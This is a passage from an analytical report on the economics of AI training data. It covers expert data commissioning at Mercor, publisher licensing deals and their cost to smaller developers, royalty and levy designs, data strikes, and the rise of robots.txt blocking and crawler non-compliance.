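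Contractors' share of the revenue may also shrink. Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46 percent next year and 56 percent in 2030, when contractors could receive at most 44 cents of each dollar customers spend. Some of the change would come from selling different products, such as simulated software, rather than from paying people less per hour.

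#### What developers order

About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year came from companies that build AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They want help with tasks such as legal reasoning, medical analysis and complicated programming, and the people who provide it include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates. Foody says, "Labs want models that do economically valuable work."

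Developers also prefer work that software can mark. This year Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of where this attention goes. The company matched 29 AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to a list of 923 American occupations. It counted an occupation as covered if at least five test questions matched one of its tasks, and only 208 occupations met that standard.

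| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Community service | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Arts and media | 13 of 40 | 33% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Computing, law and finance are all near the top, as we would expect if developers cared mostly about lucrative office work. Community service doesn't fit that explanation, since social workers and counsellors generally have little spending power. The health figure may exaggerate the gap, because the list divides medicine into many narrow occupations, and a few benchmarks can cover the most common medical questions without covering most of those occupations.

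Benchmarks are also only indirect evidence of what data developers buy, since developers keep most of their orders secret. Mercor, which sells tests as well as training data, benefits if customers notice gaps. But developers tend to pay for improvements they can measure, so fields with few tests probably get less commissioned data too.

### What buyers would leave out

A developer will commission data if it expects the data to bring in more money than it costs. Suppose a set of expert examples costs $2 million. If the examples improve answers about corporate tax, customers might pay an extra $20 million, so the developer buys them. If they improve Hausa-language answers about crop disease, farmers in northern Nigeria might gain just as much but be able to pay only $500,000. The developer would lose $1.5 million, so it doesn't commission the examples.

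The same problem arises when the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. A reporter who exposes a corrupt planning committee helps residents who never read the article or use a chatbot. A developer that paid for the investigation would collect only a small part of its value.

Paying for data does not automatically add to the information the public can use, because developers can keep commissioned data to themselves. When a tax lawyer explains a rule on a public forum, anyone can read the answer and any developer can train on it, but if a developer hires her to write the same explanation, only that developer's model learns from it. If well-paid private work replaced free public answers, models could improve while the web became less useful. No evidence here shows that this has happened, and the two activities may attract different people.

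Everyday knowledge is another likely gap, and the model that Kandpal and colleagues trained on open text was also weak in this area. Most people who know how to fix a bicycle or grow leeks in heavy clay don't do it for a living, so a developer could cover all 923 jobs on Mercor's list and still miss what they know.

Governments and public institutions already fund some of what these buyers neglect. The National Library of Norway digitised its country's newspapers long before anyone used them to train a model, and public money supports scientific collections such as the Protein Data Bank. A public body could commission examples in Hausa, as a developer commissions tax problems, and then release them to everybody.

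The private market may also broaden without help. Once developers have enough data on law and programming, spending more there achieves less, and neglected occupations become more attractive. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year and approach Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. But 茄子 reports that Mercor expects AI start-ups and large corporations to bring in more revenue than the big model developers by 2028. Much of the training those corporations want covers their own procedures, such as how one bank approves a loan. That would extend commissioned data to more workplaces but do little for Hausa farmers.

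### Would payment discourage volunteers?

Paying lawyers who charge $400 an hour will probably get them to work more, but paying people who answer forum questions for free may not, because they do it to help others, show what they know or belong to a group. Payment can weaken these motives by making a favour feel like a badly paid job, an effect economists call crowding out.

In an experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, Israeli students went door to door collecting money for charity. The researchers paid one group nothing, promised a second group a payment equal to 1 percent of what they collected, and promised a third 10 percent. The students promised 1 percent collected far less than the unpaid students. Those promised 10 percent collected more than the 1 percent group, but still slightly less than the unpaid students.

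Collecting for charity differs from writing about boilers, so the experiment can't predict what forum users would do. But it does suggest that the size of a payment matters as much as whether there is one. Less than a cent per post, as in the earlier example of a $1 billion pool, is too little to make anyone write more, but it might be enough to make a helpful person feel underpaid. Receiving a few hundred dollars a year would affect a contributor very differently.

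People may also want something other than money from AI training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals. Those participants refused more unfair offers, giving up money to teach the AI to be fair. They did so even when they would never deal with the AI themselves, and many continued after the researchers told them that the training had stopped.

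The sums were small, and participants, unlike forum users, knew exactly what the AI was learning from them. Still, some people were willing to pay to influence a model. A say in how a developer uses their work could motivate such contributors more than a fee would. The result also complicates the use of paid data, since people may behave differently when they know they are training an AI.

#### What people will accept

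Asking people to name a price for their data doesn't give a stable answer. In an experiment that Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein published in 2013, shoppers seemed to value privacy far more when they already had it. The researchers gave them either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered to swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, turning down the extra $2, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

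AI training may work similarly. A writer might demand a high price if a developer needed her permission to use her novel, but do nothing if the developer could use it unless she objected. A survey of asking prices could therefore produce very different figures depending on which rule the question assumed.

Actual deals at least show what some sellers have accepted. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list prices of €0.30 to €2 for an independent music track and $1 to $4 for a minute of video, along with the $5,000 that HarperCollins gets for a book. The author receives half of that, $2,500, which a lawyer would earn in a little over six hours at the advertised rate.

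The comparison makes sense given what each person has to do. The author has already written the book, so she needs only enough money to overcome her objections and make up for any sales she expects to lose, whereas the lawyer has to give up an afternoon. Two euros may persuade a musician to license a song they have already recorded, but it won't persuade anyone to record a new one. Licences at these prices can bring existing work into training datasets. To get new work, a developer has to pay close to what it costs to make, or rely on people who would have made it anyway.

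Even a generous licence will have little effect on contributors if an intermediary keeps the money. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 pay the people who created the material. A publisher in one of the other 17 could still use the income to fund new work by hiring more reporters, but it could also spend it on debt or dividends. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* used their union's bargaining power to secure 25 percent of the revenue.

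## Whether data costs would shut out smaller developers

A licence fee too small to change what a newspaper's reporters write can still be more than a new AI company can afford. Walk, Lemley and others worry that such fees protect the companies able to pay them against new competitors. The amount of protection depends on how large the fees are relative to the other costs of building a model, and on whether sellers will deal with newcomers at all.

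### Deal prices and computing budgets

OpenAI pays News Corp about $50 million a year and Google pays Reddit $60 million, while Quartz puts Amazon's payments to the New York Times at $20 million to $25 million. OpenAI's other reported payments are smaller: about $13 million a year to Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, $5 million to $10 million to the Financial Times, and at least $16 million to the magazine group People Inc.

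Adding News Corp brings those payments to between $84 million and $89 million a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, so the four publishers cost it a little over 1 percent of that. Price (2026), in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, reports that OpenAI has agreements with about 35 publishers. Even if each received as much as News Corp, the total would be $1.75 billion a year, a quarter of the 2024 computing bill.

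Undisclosed deals would have to be enormous for licence fees to rival spending on data centres and equipment. AI companies committed an estimated $2.9 billion in licence fees in 2025, according to AdExchanger's *On Neutral Ground*, more than four times the disclosed total that Jia and colleagues found. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, mostly on data centres and equipment. The whole industry's estimated licence fees for 2025 equal less than 2 percent of that forecast, although some of Alphabet's machines are for customers who rent them.

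Paying for data would take up a much larger share of a smaller developer's budget. At the reported prices, licensing content from News Corp, Reddit and the New York Times would cost up to $135 million a year in total.

| Developer | Money available | $135 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $180 billion in capital spending, 2026 | 0.08% |
| OpenAI | $7 billion spent on computing, 2024 | 1.9% |
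| Mistral | About $2 billion raised in September 2025 | 7% |
| Allen Institute for AI | About $30 million a year for open models | 440% |

The Allen Institute is a non-profit in Seattle that publishes its models' weights, code and training data. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to its work on open models with several universities, a large sum by academic standards. Paying News Corp alone would cost more than that. Mistral could afford all three sources, though the cost would be noticeable.

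At today's prices, a well-funded start-up seems able to afford the data with some inconvenience, while a university seems unable to afford it at all. But these prices shut out only developers that need the material, and leaving out English-language news caused little loss in the training experiments.

Sellers might also charge small buyers less, though we have hardly any evidence that they do. Lemley told The European (*AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, 2026) that the market for training licences is still largely limited to famous news sources and companies such as Getty Images that can supply a lot of material at once. A start-up that wants a small, inexpensive licence may find nobody selling one.

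Commissioning data is probably already a more expensive barrier than licensing it. Mercor's revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, mostly from companies that build models, is about twelve times what OpenAI pays News Corp in a year. A start-up with free access to every newspaper would still lack the legal, medical and programming tasks that this money bought. Changing copyright law would not remove that cost, because experts will not write the tasks without pay.

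Licences can also help a small developer find customers. Microsoft and Google promise to cover business customers' legal costs if a copyright owner sues over a model's output. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Courtney Radsch, who studies the licensing market at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, says smaller companies can't afford to make that promise. A bank choosing a chatbot may well prefer a start-up with licensed data to one that scraped all its data and has no money to defend a lawsuit.

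### What a whole training corpus might cost

The deals so far cover selected sources. If the law required payment for all training data, the bill would depend on the price of ordinary text, which has no market. One starting point for an estimate is Norway, which pays its press NOK 45 million a year for the use of newspapers in training language models.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. The newspaper collection in Mímir, the Norwegian training experiment, held 9 billion words. At NOK 45 million a year, that comes to NOK 5 per thousand words, or about 50 US cents at ten kroner to the dollar. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, or about 11.25 trillion English words, which would cost about NOK 56 billion ($5.6 billion) a year at the same rate.

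Alphabet could pay that with about 3 percent of its planned capital spending. For OpenAI, it would have been nearly half of the $12 billion in annual revenue the company claimed in 2025. Mistral would use up everything it raised in September 2025 in a little over four months, and the Allen Institute would need more than 180 times its budget for open models.

The real price could easily be far lower. Norwegian newspapers are carefully edited and have few substitutes in their language, while a developer can easily replace one English hotel review with another. If the Norwegian payment covers more text than the 9 billion words in the experiment, the price per word is also lower than calculated here. Developers would also leave out much of the web rather than pay 50 cents per thousand words for it.

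The cost could also be much higher for the best material. HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title comes to $50 per thousand words for a 100,000-word book, a hundred times the Norwegian rate. The New York Times writes about 35 million words a year, so if Amazon were paying only for new articles, $25 million would be about $700 per thousand words. Amazon presumably also values the archive and the right to show articles, so dividing a deal's price by a word count can give unreliable results.

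#### Paying writers' wages

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to hire people to write the training text from scratch. They assumed that a writer types 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost $2.14 and a 70,000-word novel costs about $150. They chose these assumptions to underestimate the cost. By their method, writing the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost about $86,000, whereas producing its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

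| Basis for the price | Per thousand words | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian newspapers | $0.50 a year | $5.6 billion a year |
| Typing at the minimum wage | $2.14 once | $24 billion |
| HarperCollins books | $50 once | $560 billion |
| Producing the Encyclopaedia Britannica | $800 once | $9 trillion |

Kandpal and Raffel applied the minimum-wage price to 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and found that the text would usually have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. They then compared the cost of a recent dataset with annual revenue at ten organisations. The data would have cost more than 10 percent of a year's revenue at eight of them, and more than a full year's revenue at three. They concluded that only the wealthiest companies could afford to pay contributors up front.

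This is a useful estimate of how much work went into the text, but a poor estimate of what a developer would pay. Rather than hire typists to recreate the web, a developer would train on less text, repeat the text it had or use free sources. Developers could also split the cost of text they all train on. Comparing a one-off cost with a single year's revenue also makes it look larger than it would if spread over several years.

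The comparison does suggest that a price per word would fall hardest on developers that train cheaply. The text for GPT-4 would have cost about 300 times as much as its training run, and the text for DeepSeek-V3 about 6,000 times as much. DeepSeek's ratio is higher mainly because its training cost so little, a reported $5.6 million or so for the final run. At the Norwegian rate, its data would have cost about a thousand times as much as that run. A newcomer can compete by using computers more efficiently, as DeepSeek did, but a price per word would charge it the same as a less efficient rival for the same text.

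### Exclusive deals and closed websites

A start-up can't buy material that its owner has licensed exclusively to another company, but few of the large, publicly known licences appear to be exclusive. News Corp, the New York Times and People Inc. each sell to at least two large AI companies. People Inc.'s licensing and other revenue rose 26 percent to $40.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of its deal with Meta, according to Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain*.

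The contracts are confidential, so some could still give one buyer exclusive rights to a particular use. A publisher that sells to several large companies also might not sell to a start-up.

Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, defends some exclusive contracts because they can fund the cleaning and labelling of data that nobody would otherwise prepare. This defence is reasonable for a new medical dataset but weak for a newspaper archive, which already exists and needs much less preparation. Developers usually keep exclusive use of the data they commission.

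A website can achieve much the same result as an exclusive contract by blocking companies that don't have a licence. Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit planned to begin testing a version of its site that only logged-in users can read in the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it. If Reddit adopts this everywhere, Google's and OpenAI's licences will become more valuable and start-ups will lose free access to new posts, though many older posts survive in datasets that anyone can download.

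Reddit can afford to ignore small buyers. Its advertising revenue was $847 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Google's licence fee comes to $15 million a quarter, less than 2 percent of that. Investors still care about big licences. Reddit's shares fell 21 percent after it reported results without announcing any new ones, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026). That gives Reddit's managers much more reason to seek another deal the size of Google's than to spend time on a start-up offering $50,000.

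### Companies that own both data and models

Google, Meta and xAI can train on material from platforms they own. Google has YouTube, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and xAI merged with the social network X in 2025. Users of these platforms, like Reddit's users, accepted terms that let the platforms reuse their posts. A start-up that wants a lot of recent conversation may have to pay Reddit $60 million a year, while Meta can use public comments on its own sites for free. X's developer rules forbid using its posts to train large models.

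A payment rule could widen this gap. If developers had to pay only for material they obtained from other companies, a start-up would have to buy conversations to train on, while Meta could use those of its own users without paying. If contributors had a right to payment whenever anyone trained on their work, Google would owe money to people who make YouTube videos, and Meta would owe its users. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide whether accepting a platform's terms counts as a licence. If it does, newcomers would have to pay for the kind of data that some of their largest rivals could use without further payment.

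Google also has an advantage in collecting other people's material. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that Google controls about 85 percent of search traffic, so publishers find it very hard to block its crawlers. Publishers lose almost nothing by blocking a start-up's crawler, because it brings them hardly any readers. Cloudflare, which handles about 20 percent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in 2025. Blocking unpaid scraping can therefore leave Google with free access while everyone else has to negotiate.

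When Google started, it sent a publisher one visitor for every two pages it crawled. It now crawls 13 to 16 pages per visitor, according to Radsch. Price puts the figure at about 1,700 for OpenAI and about 73,000 for Anthropic. This is why publishers want to charge AI companies, and why they treat Google differently from the rest.

### Licensing marketplaces

Negotiating separately with every publisher is slow even for large companies. Radsch says only a couple of people at OpenAI handle its publisher deals. A marketplace with standard terms could let a start-up license data without hiring even that many.

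Microsoft opened a content marketplace in February 2026. Publishers set their terms, AI companies choose what to use, and payment depends on use, according to Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026). Microsoft was the first buyer, for its Copilot chatbot, and Yahoo was next. The marketplace started with eight invited publishers, though Microsoft says it will be open to publishers of all sizes. Amazon is also trying a marketplace, according to the Reuters Institute.

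Paying by use suits small companies because their fees rise only as their use does. If a publisher charged one cent each time a chatbot fetched an article, a start-up that answered 100,000 questions a month with three articles each would owe $3,000 a month, and a company with a thousand times as many questions would owe $3 million. But Microsoft's marketplace sells articles for use in answers, not for training, so it helps companies that build search products on somebody else's model more than those that want to train their own.

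#### Who takes a cut

Radsch and Karina Montoya studied these marketplaces for *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a 2026 report published by the Open Markets Institute's Center for Journalism and Liberty. They drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, according to the institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

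The marketplaces' cuts range from zero to 50 percent. TollBit, a start-up that charges crawlers for access, takes no fee from publishers. ProRata keeps 50 percent of what its search tool earns, but this is not really comparable to a marketplace commission because ProRata also built and runs the tool. Radsch compares cuts of 30 percent with the commissions of Apple's and Google's app stores, which she attributes to monopoly power.

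A marketplace's commission can raise prices for buyers as well as reduce sellers' income. If a publisher insists on receiving 70 cents for an article, the buyer pays 70 cents with no commission, $1 with a 30 percent commission, and $1.40 with a 50 percent commission.

The commission matters more when the marketplace's owner also sells AI products, because the owner then has a conflict of interest. Microsoft does not state its commission, but suppose it were 30 percent. A start-up would pay $1 for the article, and 30 cents of that would go to a competitor. When Copilot used the same article, Microsoft would pay the 30 cents to itself, so its real cost would be 70 cents. Microsoft could also see which articles its competitors found most useful.

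In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch says publishers are in a "double bind". AI companies' products take away their readers, and the same companies run the markets where publishers try to recover the lost revenue. She thinks Google and Microsoft can dominate without exclusive contracts because they set standards, know more than the other side and operate at enormous scale. (Both companies donate to Brookings.) Her worry is plausible, but the marketplaces are less than two years old, and her evidence for how they will develop comes mostly from the history of search and online advertising.

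The RSL Collective, a non-profit, plans to offer its members' work under a single licence. About 1,500 media organisations had joined when the Reuters Institute described it, but the licence was not yet active. The licence would remove most of the negotiation, but small developers might still be unable to afford it unless the price varied with the buyer's size.

#### Buying from scrapers

A start-up can also buy articles from companies that scrape the web, such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) cites an estimate that this market is worth about $1 billion. Very little of that money reaches newsrooms.

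Developers willing to accept the legal risk can still get data cheaply by ignoring websites' restrictions on crawling. The share of AI crawlers that ignored these restrictions rose from 3.3 to 12.9 percent in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute. Stricter enforcement would help publishers collect payment, but it would also remove a cheap source of data that some small developers rely on.

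### Countries without payment and open-weight models

A national rule on payment would not cover every developer. Japan and Singapore have broad copyright exceptions that allow commercial companies to copy works for training, with some conditions. A company that had to pay in Germany could train its models in either country instead, unless Germany also charged for models trained abroad. Large companies could do this more easily because they already have offices and data centres in many countries. A start-up could rent computers in Singapore, but it would need foreign legal advice, and a German university would probably have to keep training in Germany.

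Where a payment rule applies matters less to companies that can use open-weight models instead of doing their own pretraining. A start-up in Munich that wants to sell an assistant for tax lawyers could download a Chinese model, train it further on tax problems and connect it to a database of German law. It would pay nothing for the trillions of tokens used to pretrain the model. A payment rule that applied only to pretraining in Europe wouldn't stop this company, but it could stop another European company from building a base model.

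Abbott emphasises the first kind of company, arguing that training frontier models is only one part of the industry. He also cites a Stanford report showing that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models on some benchmarks shrank from 8 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones.

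That is close enough for many businesses, but data costs could still do harm. If developers of open-weight models had to pay for training text, they might stop releasing the weights, since a company can't easily recover a licence fee from something it gives away. The Munich start-up would then depend on developers in countries that still allowed free training. Europe could still have plenty of AI companies, but fewer of them might control the models they use.

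### How the form of payment affects entry

How a developer pays can matter more than how much contributors receive in total. The table applies four possible payment rules to a start-up with $20 million in annual sales, a large developer with $12 billion and a non-profit that gives its model away. The 5 percent rate is an assumption.

| Payment rule | Start-up | Large developer | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
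| Flat fee of $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 50 cents per thousand words, for 15 trillion tokens | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 5 percent of sales | $1 million | $600 million | $0 |
| 5 percent of sales above $50 million | $0 | $597.5 million | $0 |

A flat fee or a price per word raises barriers to entry the most. Kandpal and Raffel propose royalties as a lighter burden for small organisations, and point out that contributors could earn more from them than from any fixed fee if a model became very profitable. Contributors also take on some of the risk, since they get nothing if a start-up fails. Peukert expects larger companies to pay most of the money under a statutory licence.

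The benefit to small developers disappears if sellers insist on a large minimum payment, as record companies often do with streaming services. A licence that costs 5 percent of sales or $10 million, whichever is greater, would take half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales. Even without a minimum, a royalty of about 50 percent, as in Peukert's simulation, might force a start-up to raise its prices sharply, while a rival with a profitable advertising business could absorb the loss and keep its prices low.

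Regulators would also have to define AI revenue. OpenAI sells subscriptions, which are easy to count, but Google puts AI answers next to search advertisements, and Meta can give a model away to keep people on Instagram. If the levy covered only direct sales of AI services, it could fall most heavily on independent developers. Including a share of advertising income would be fairer, but that share would be much harder to calculate.

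Exempting small developers lowers the barrier further and costs contributors very little. In the example, ignoring the first $50 million of sales reduces the large developer's payment by only $2.5 million. Radsch suggests size thresholds like those in EU law, which puts stricter duties on very large online platforms. It would be better to charge only for sales above the threshold. If the 5 percent applied to all sales once a company passed $50 million, a company that grew from $49 million to $51 million would owe $2.55 million, more than the $2 million it added in sales.

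A large company could also exploit an exemption by paying a small laboratory to train a model without licences and then using the model in its own products. To prevent this, the large company would have to owe the royalty on its sales no matter who trained the model. A university could then publish its model's weights for free without giving Google a way to avoid the royalty.

Even a start-up that owed no money could struggle with audits and reporting duties, which Abbott warns fall hardest on small firms. Developers would need little more than their accounts to comply with a levy based on revenue, but if they all had to identify the owner of each page in their corpus, they would need records that nobody has for much of the web.

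## Whether contributors can withhold data together

A regulator can set a royalty rate or exempt small developers, but contributors who negotiate for themselves have to rely on the threat of withholding their data. They will get a good price only if the developer believes they can refuse a bad one and that their refusal would hurt the developer.

### Ways to refuse

A Reddit user can stop posting or delete old posts. A newspaper can use its robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, or set its servers to block them. *Data Leverage* (2020) uses the term "data strike" for withholding or deleting data to pressure a company. Unlike people who boycott a product, strikers can keep using it. They might keep watching Netflix, for example, but stop rating films. People can also give their data to a competitor they prefer, which researchers call conscious data contribution.

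### Strikes against film recommenders

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against a film recommendation system, using a million ratings from 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each simulation, they chose strikers at random, deleted their ratings and retrained the system on the rest. The strikers then saw films ranked by average rating, because the system no longer had data on their tastes.

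If a user liked ten films, the researchers counted how many of them the system put in that user's top ten. With everyone's data, the system found 77.4 percent of the films people liked. A strike by 30 percent of users lowered this to 76.7 percent. That drop was about half the benefit of personalisation, since a system with no personalisation scored only about 1.4 points below the full one. A boycott by the same share of users cut the score to 53.9 percent, because the system could no longer recommend anything to the people who had left.

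Strikes did less damage to a system with 20 million ratings than to one with fewer ratings. When 30 percent of the larger system's users went on strike, 37 percent of the benefit disappeared, and the strikers bore most of the loss. The other users lost 4.2 percent of the benefit, compared with 25.4 percent in the smaller dataset. About 77 percent of users would have had to strike to hurt the others as much as in the smaller dataset.

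The 4.2 percent figure is the better guide to language models. A striker gets worse film recommendations because the system has no data about her, but a novelist who withholds her books can still use the same chatbot as everyone else. Her strike therefore hurts the developer only if the model gets worse for other people.

When strikers had something in common, they did more damage to users like them than to other users. When half the women went on strike, recommendations worsened about four times as much for the remaining women as for everyone else. A strike by most of the specialists in a narrow field might therefore have some effect even on a very large model.

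### Giving data to a competitor

Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, compared strikes with giving data to a small competitor. They tested four tasks: recommending films, recommending Pinterest images, classifying pictures and spotting toxic comments. When 20 percent of users gave it their data, the competitor closed at least 80 percent of the gap between its starting performance and that of a model trained on everyone's data. When 30 percent gave their data, also deleting it from the large company closed at most another 5 percent of the gap.

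The first data a model gets improves it far more than the last. So when some users move from a large company to a small one, the large company loses little and the small one gains a lot. But the simulations used models that took little computing power to train. A fifth of the text Meta used for Llama 3 would be 3 trillion tokens, and a competitor would need a great deal of computing power to train on it.

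Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* that people in the EU and Quebec have a right to take their chatbot conversations, including the model's reasoning, to another provider. In their experiment, a large Llama model answered four sets of test questions, each representing a different community, and they trained a much smaller model on the answers. Each community got better results when it pooled its data with another's. But real conversations are much messier than test questions, and a company could alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models, and it is unclear how that rule fits with a legal right to move one's data.

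### What a language model loses

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) provides newer evidence on the effects of missing training data. It is about developers removing dangerous material, not contributors going on strike. In one experiment, a model learned chess by predicting moves. The researchers left the complete games in its training text but stopped it from learning from some of the moves players made when in check. They then tested whether it would choose a legal escape from check over a move that left the king in danger.

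The model learned part of the skill from the rest of the games. If it learns from a share f of the relevant examples, its odds of choosing a legal escape are

odds with share f = odds with all examples × (f + τ) / (1 + τ),

where τ measures how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, compared with what the skill's own examples add. In the chess models, τ was about 0.15 early in training but only about 0.015 later on.

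The table applies the formula to a position where a model trained on all the examples would have a 90 percent chance of choosing a legal escape.

| Share of examples withheld | Chance early in training | Chance later in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 87% | 86% |
| 70% | 78% | 74% |
| 90% | 66% | 50% |
| All | 54% | 12% |

If contributors behaved like these examples, a strike by 30 percent of them would hardly be noticed, while a complete strike would do more damage as models improved.

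Models also recovered quickly once the withheld examples came back. Chess models reached the target level with less than 1 percent of the training needed from scratch, or up to 7.5 percent counting a warm-up period. The further a model had progressed in general, the less extra training it needed. A larger model whose training text contained very little Rust, a programming language, caught up in much the same way. A developer might therefore end even a complete strike by buying data from one member or commissioning a small amount of replacement data.

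The formula worked well for check and the capitals of countries, but less well for some other skills. It also assumes that examples are missing at random, so reporters with exclusive stories may have more bargaining power than these results suggest.

### How much of the web restricts AI crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the best-known measurement of websites' refusal to be crawled, audited 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. It counted a site's text as restricted if the site's robots.txt file completely barred at least one major AI or archiving organisation. By that measure, the restricted share of text rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year.

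| Date | What the researchers counted | Share restricted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | All text in three datasets | 5–7% | Longpre and colleagues |
| April 2024 | Text from the largest sources | 20–33% | Longpre and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Top million sites that block OpenAI's training crawler | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| September 2025 | Top thousand sites that block it | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
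| November 2026 | Sites among the top 10,000 that block it | 16.8% | AnswerIndex |

The 2025 figures come from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). The latest figure comes from AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026). The rows don't form a single trend, because the first two count text and the others count websites.

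AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2 percent of sites blocked AI crawlers, then corrected the figure to 16.8 percent. It had counted 715 sites as blocking because they denied access to their robots.txt file, but the technical standard allows a crawler to treat that response as permission. Some of those sites probably do block AI crawlers, so the corrected figure may be a little low. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published by Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, gives a much higher figure for top sites, perhaps because it uses a broader definition.

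Publishers have also begun to block every bot they haven't approved. Reuters and Time had done so by June 2026, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). The Wall Street Journal joined them in November, as Deck (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*.

Reliable news outlets block AI crawlers much more often than unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 percent of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with under 4 percent of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60 percent of reputable news sites and 9 percent of misinformation sites blocked at least one AI crawler.

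Crawler restrictions could leave models with worse material about current affairs. In FineWeb, the share from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 percent in the 2020 release to 0.26 percent in the 2025 release. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no fall in the educational quality of FineWeb as a whole, and nobody has shown that crawler restrictions caused all of the decline in news.

### Whether crawlers obey

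Crawlers can ignore the instructions in a robots.txt file. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed them. But TollBit, the start-up that charges crawlers for access, reports a growing number of violations. Its *State of the AI Bots* for the second quarter of 2025 put the share of AI bots' requests that bypassed robots.txt at 13 percent. By the fourth quarter the share had risen to 30 percent, according to Digiday.

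TollBit benefits if publishers think robots.txt doesn't work, but both sets of findings could be right because crawlers have different purposes. OpenAI has one bot that collects training data and another that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. The company says robots.txt may not apply to the second (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*). PPC Land, which covers digital marketing, reports that Perplexity takes the same position and that Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, while Anthropic says all its bots obey it. Crawling in response to users' requests grew more than fifteenfold in 2025, according to figures in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

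A publisher can therefore refuse training more reliably than retrieval, at least with the largest developers. But if a chatbot fetches an article for a user and the developer later trains on the conversation, the article can end up in the training data even though the publisher blocked the training crawler.

Publishers can also block bots at the server, which works better than asking them to stay away. Bay City News, a local news organisation in California, did this after bots ignored its robots.txt file (Nakashima, 2026, *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*). But some bots, from Google and other companies, collect pages for both search and AI, so blocking them can make a publisher harder to find in search. These bots make more than a third of crawler requests, according to *terms.txt* (2026).

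### Copies and models that already exist

Even perfect blocking affects only future crawling. Fan and colleagues explain that Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt instructions when it visits, but developers can still download what it collected earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20 percent of the text in FineWeb-Edu from before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl's bot.

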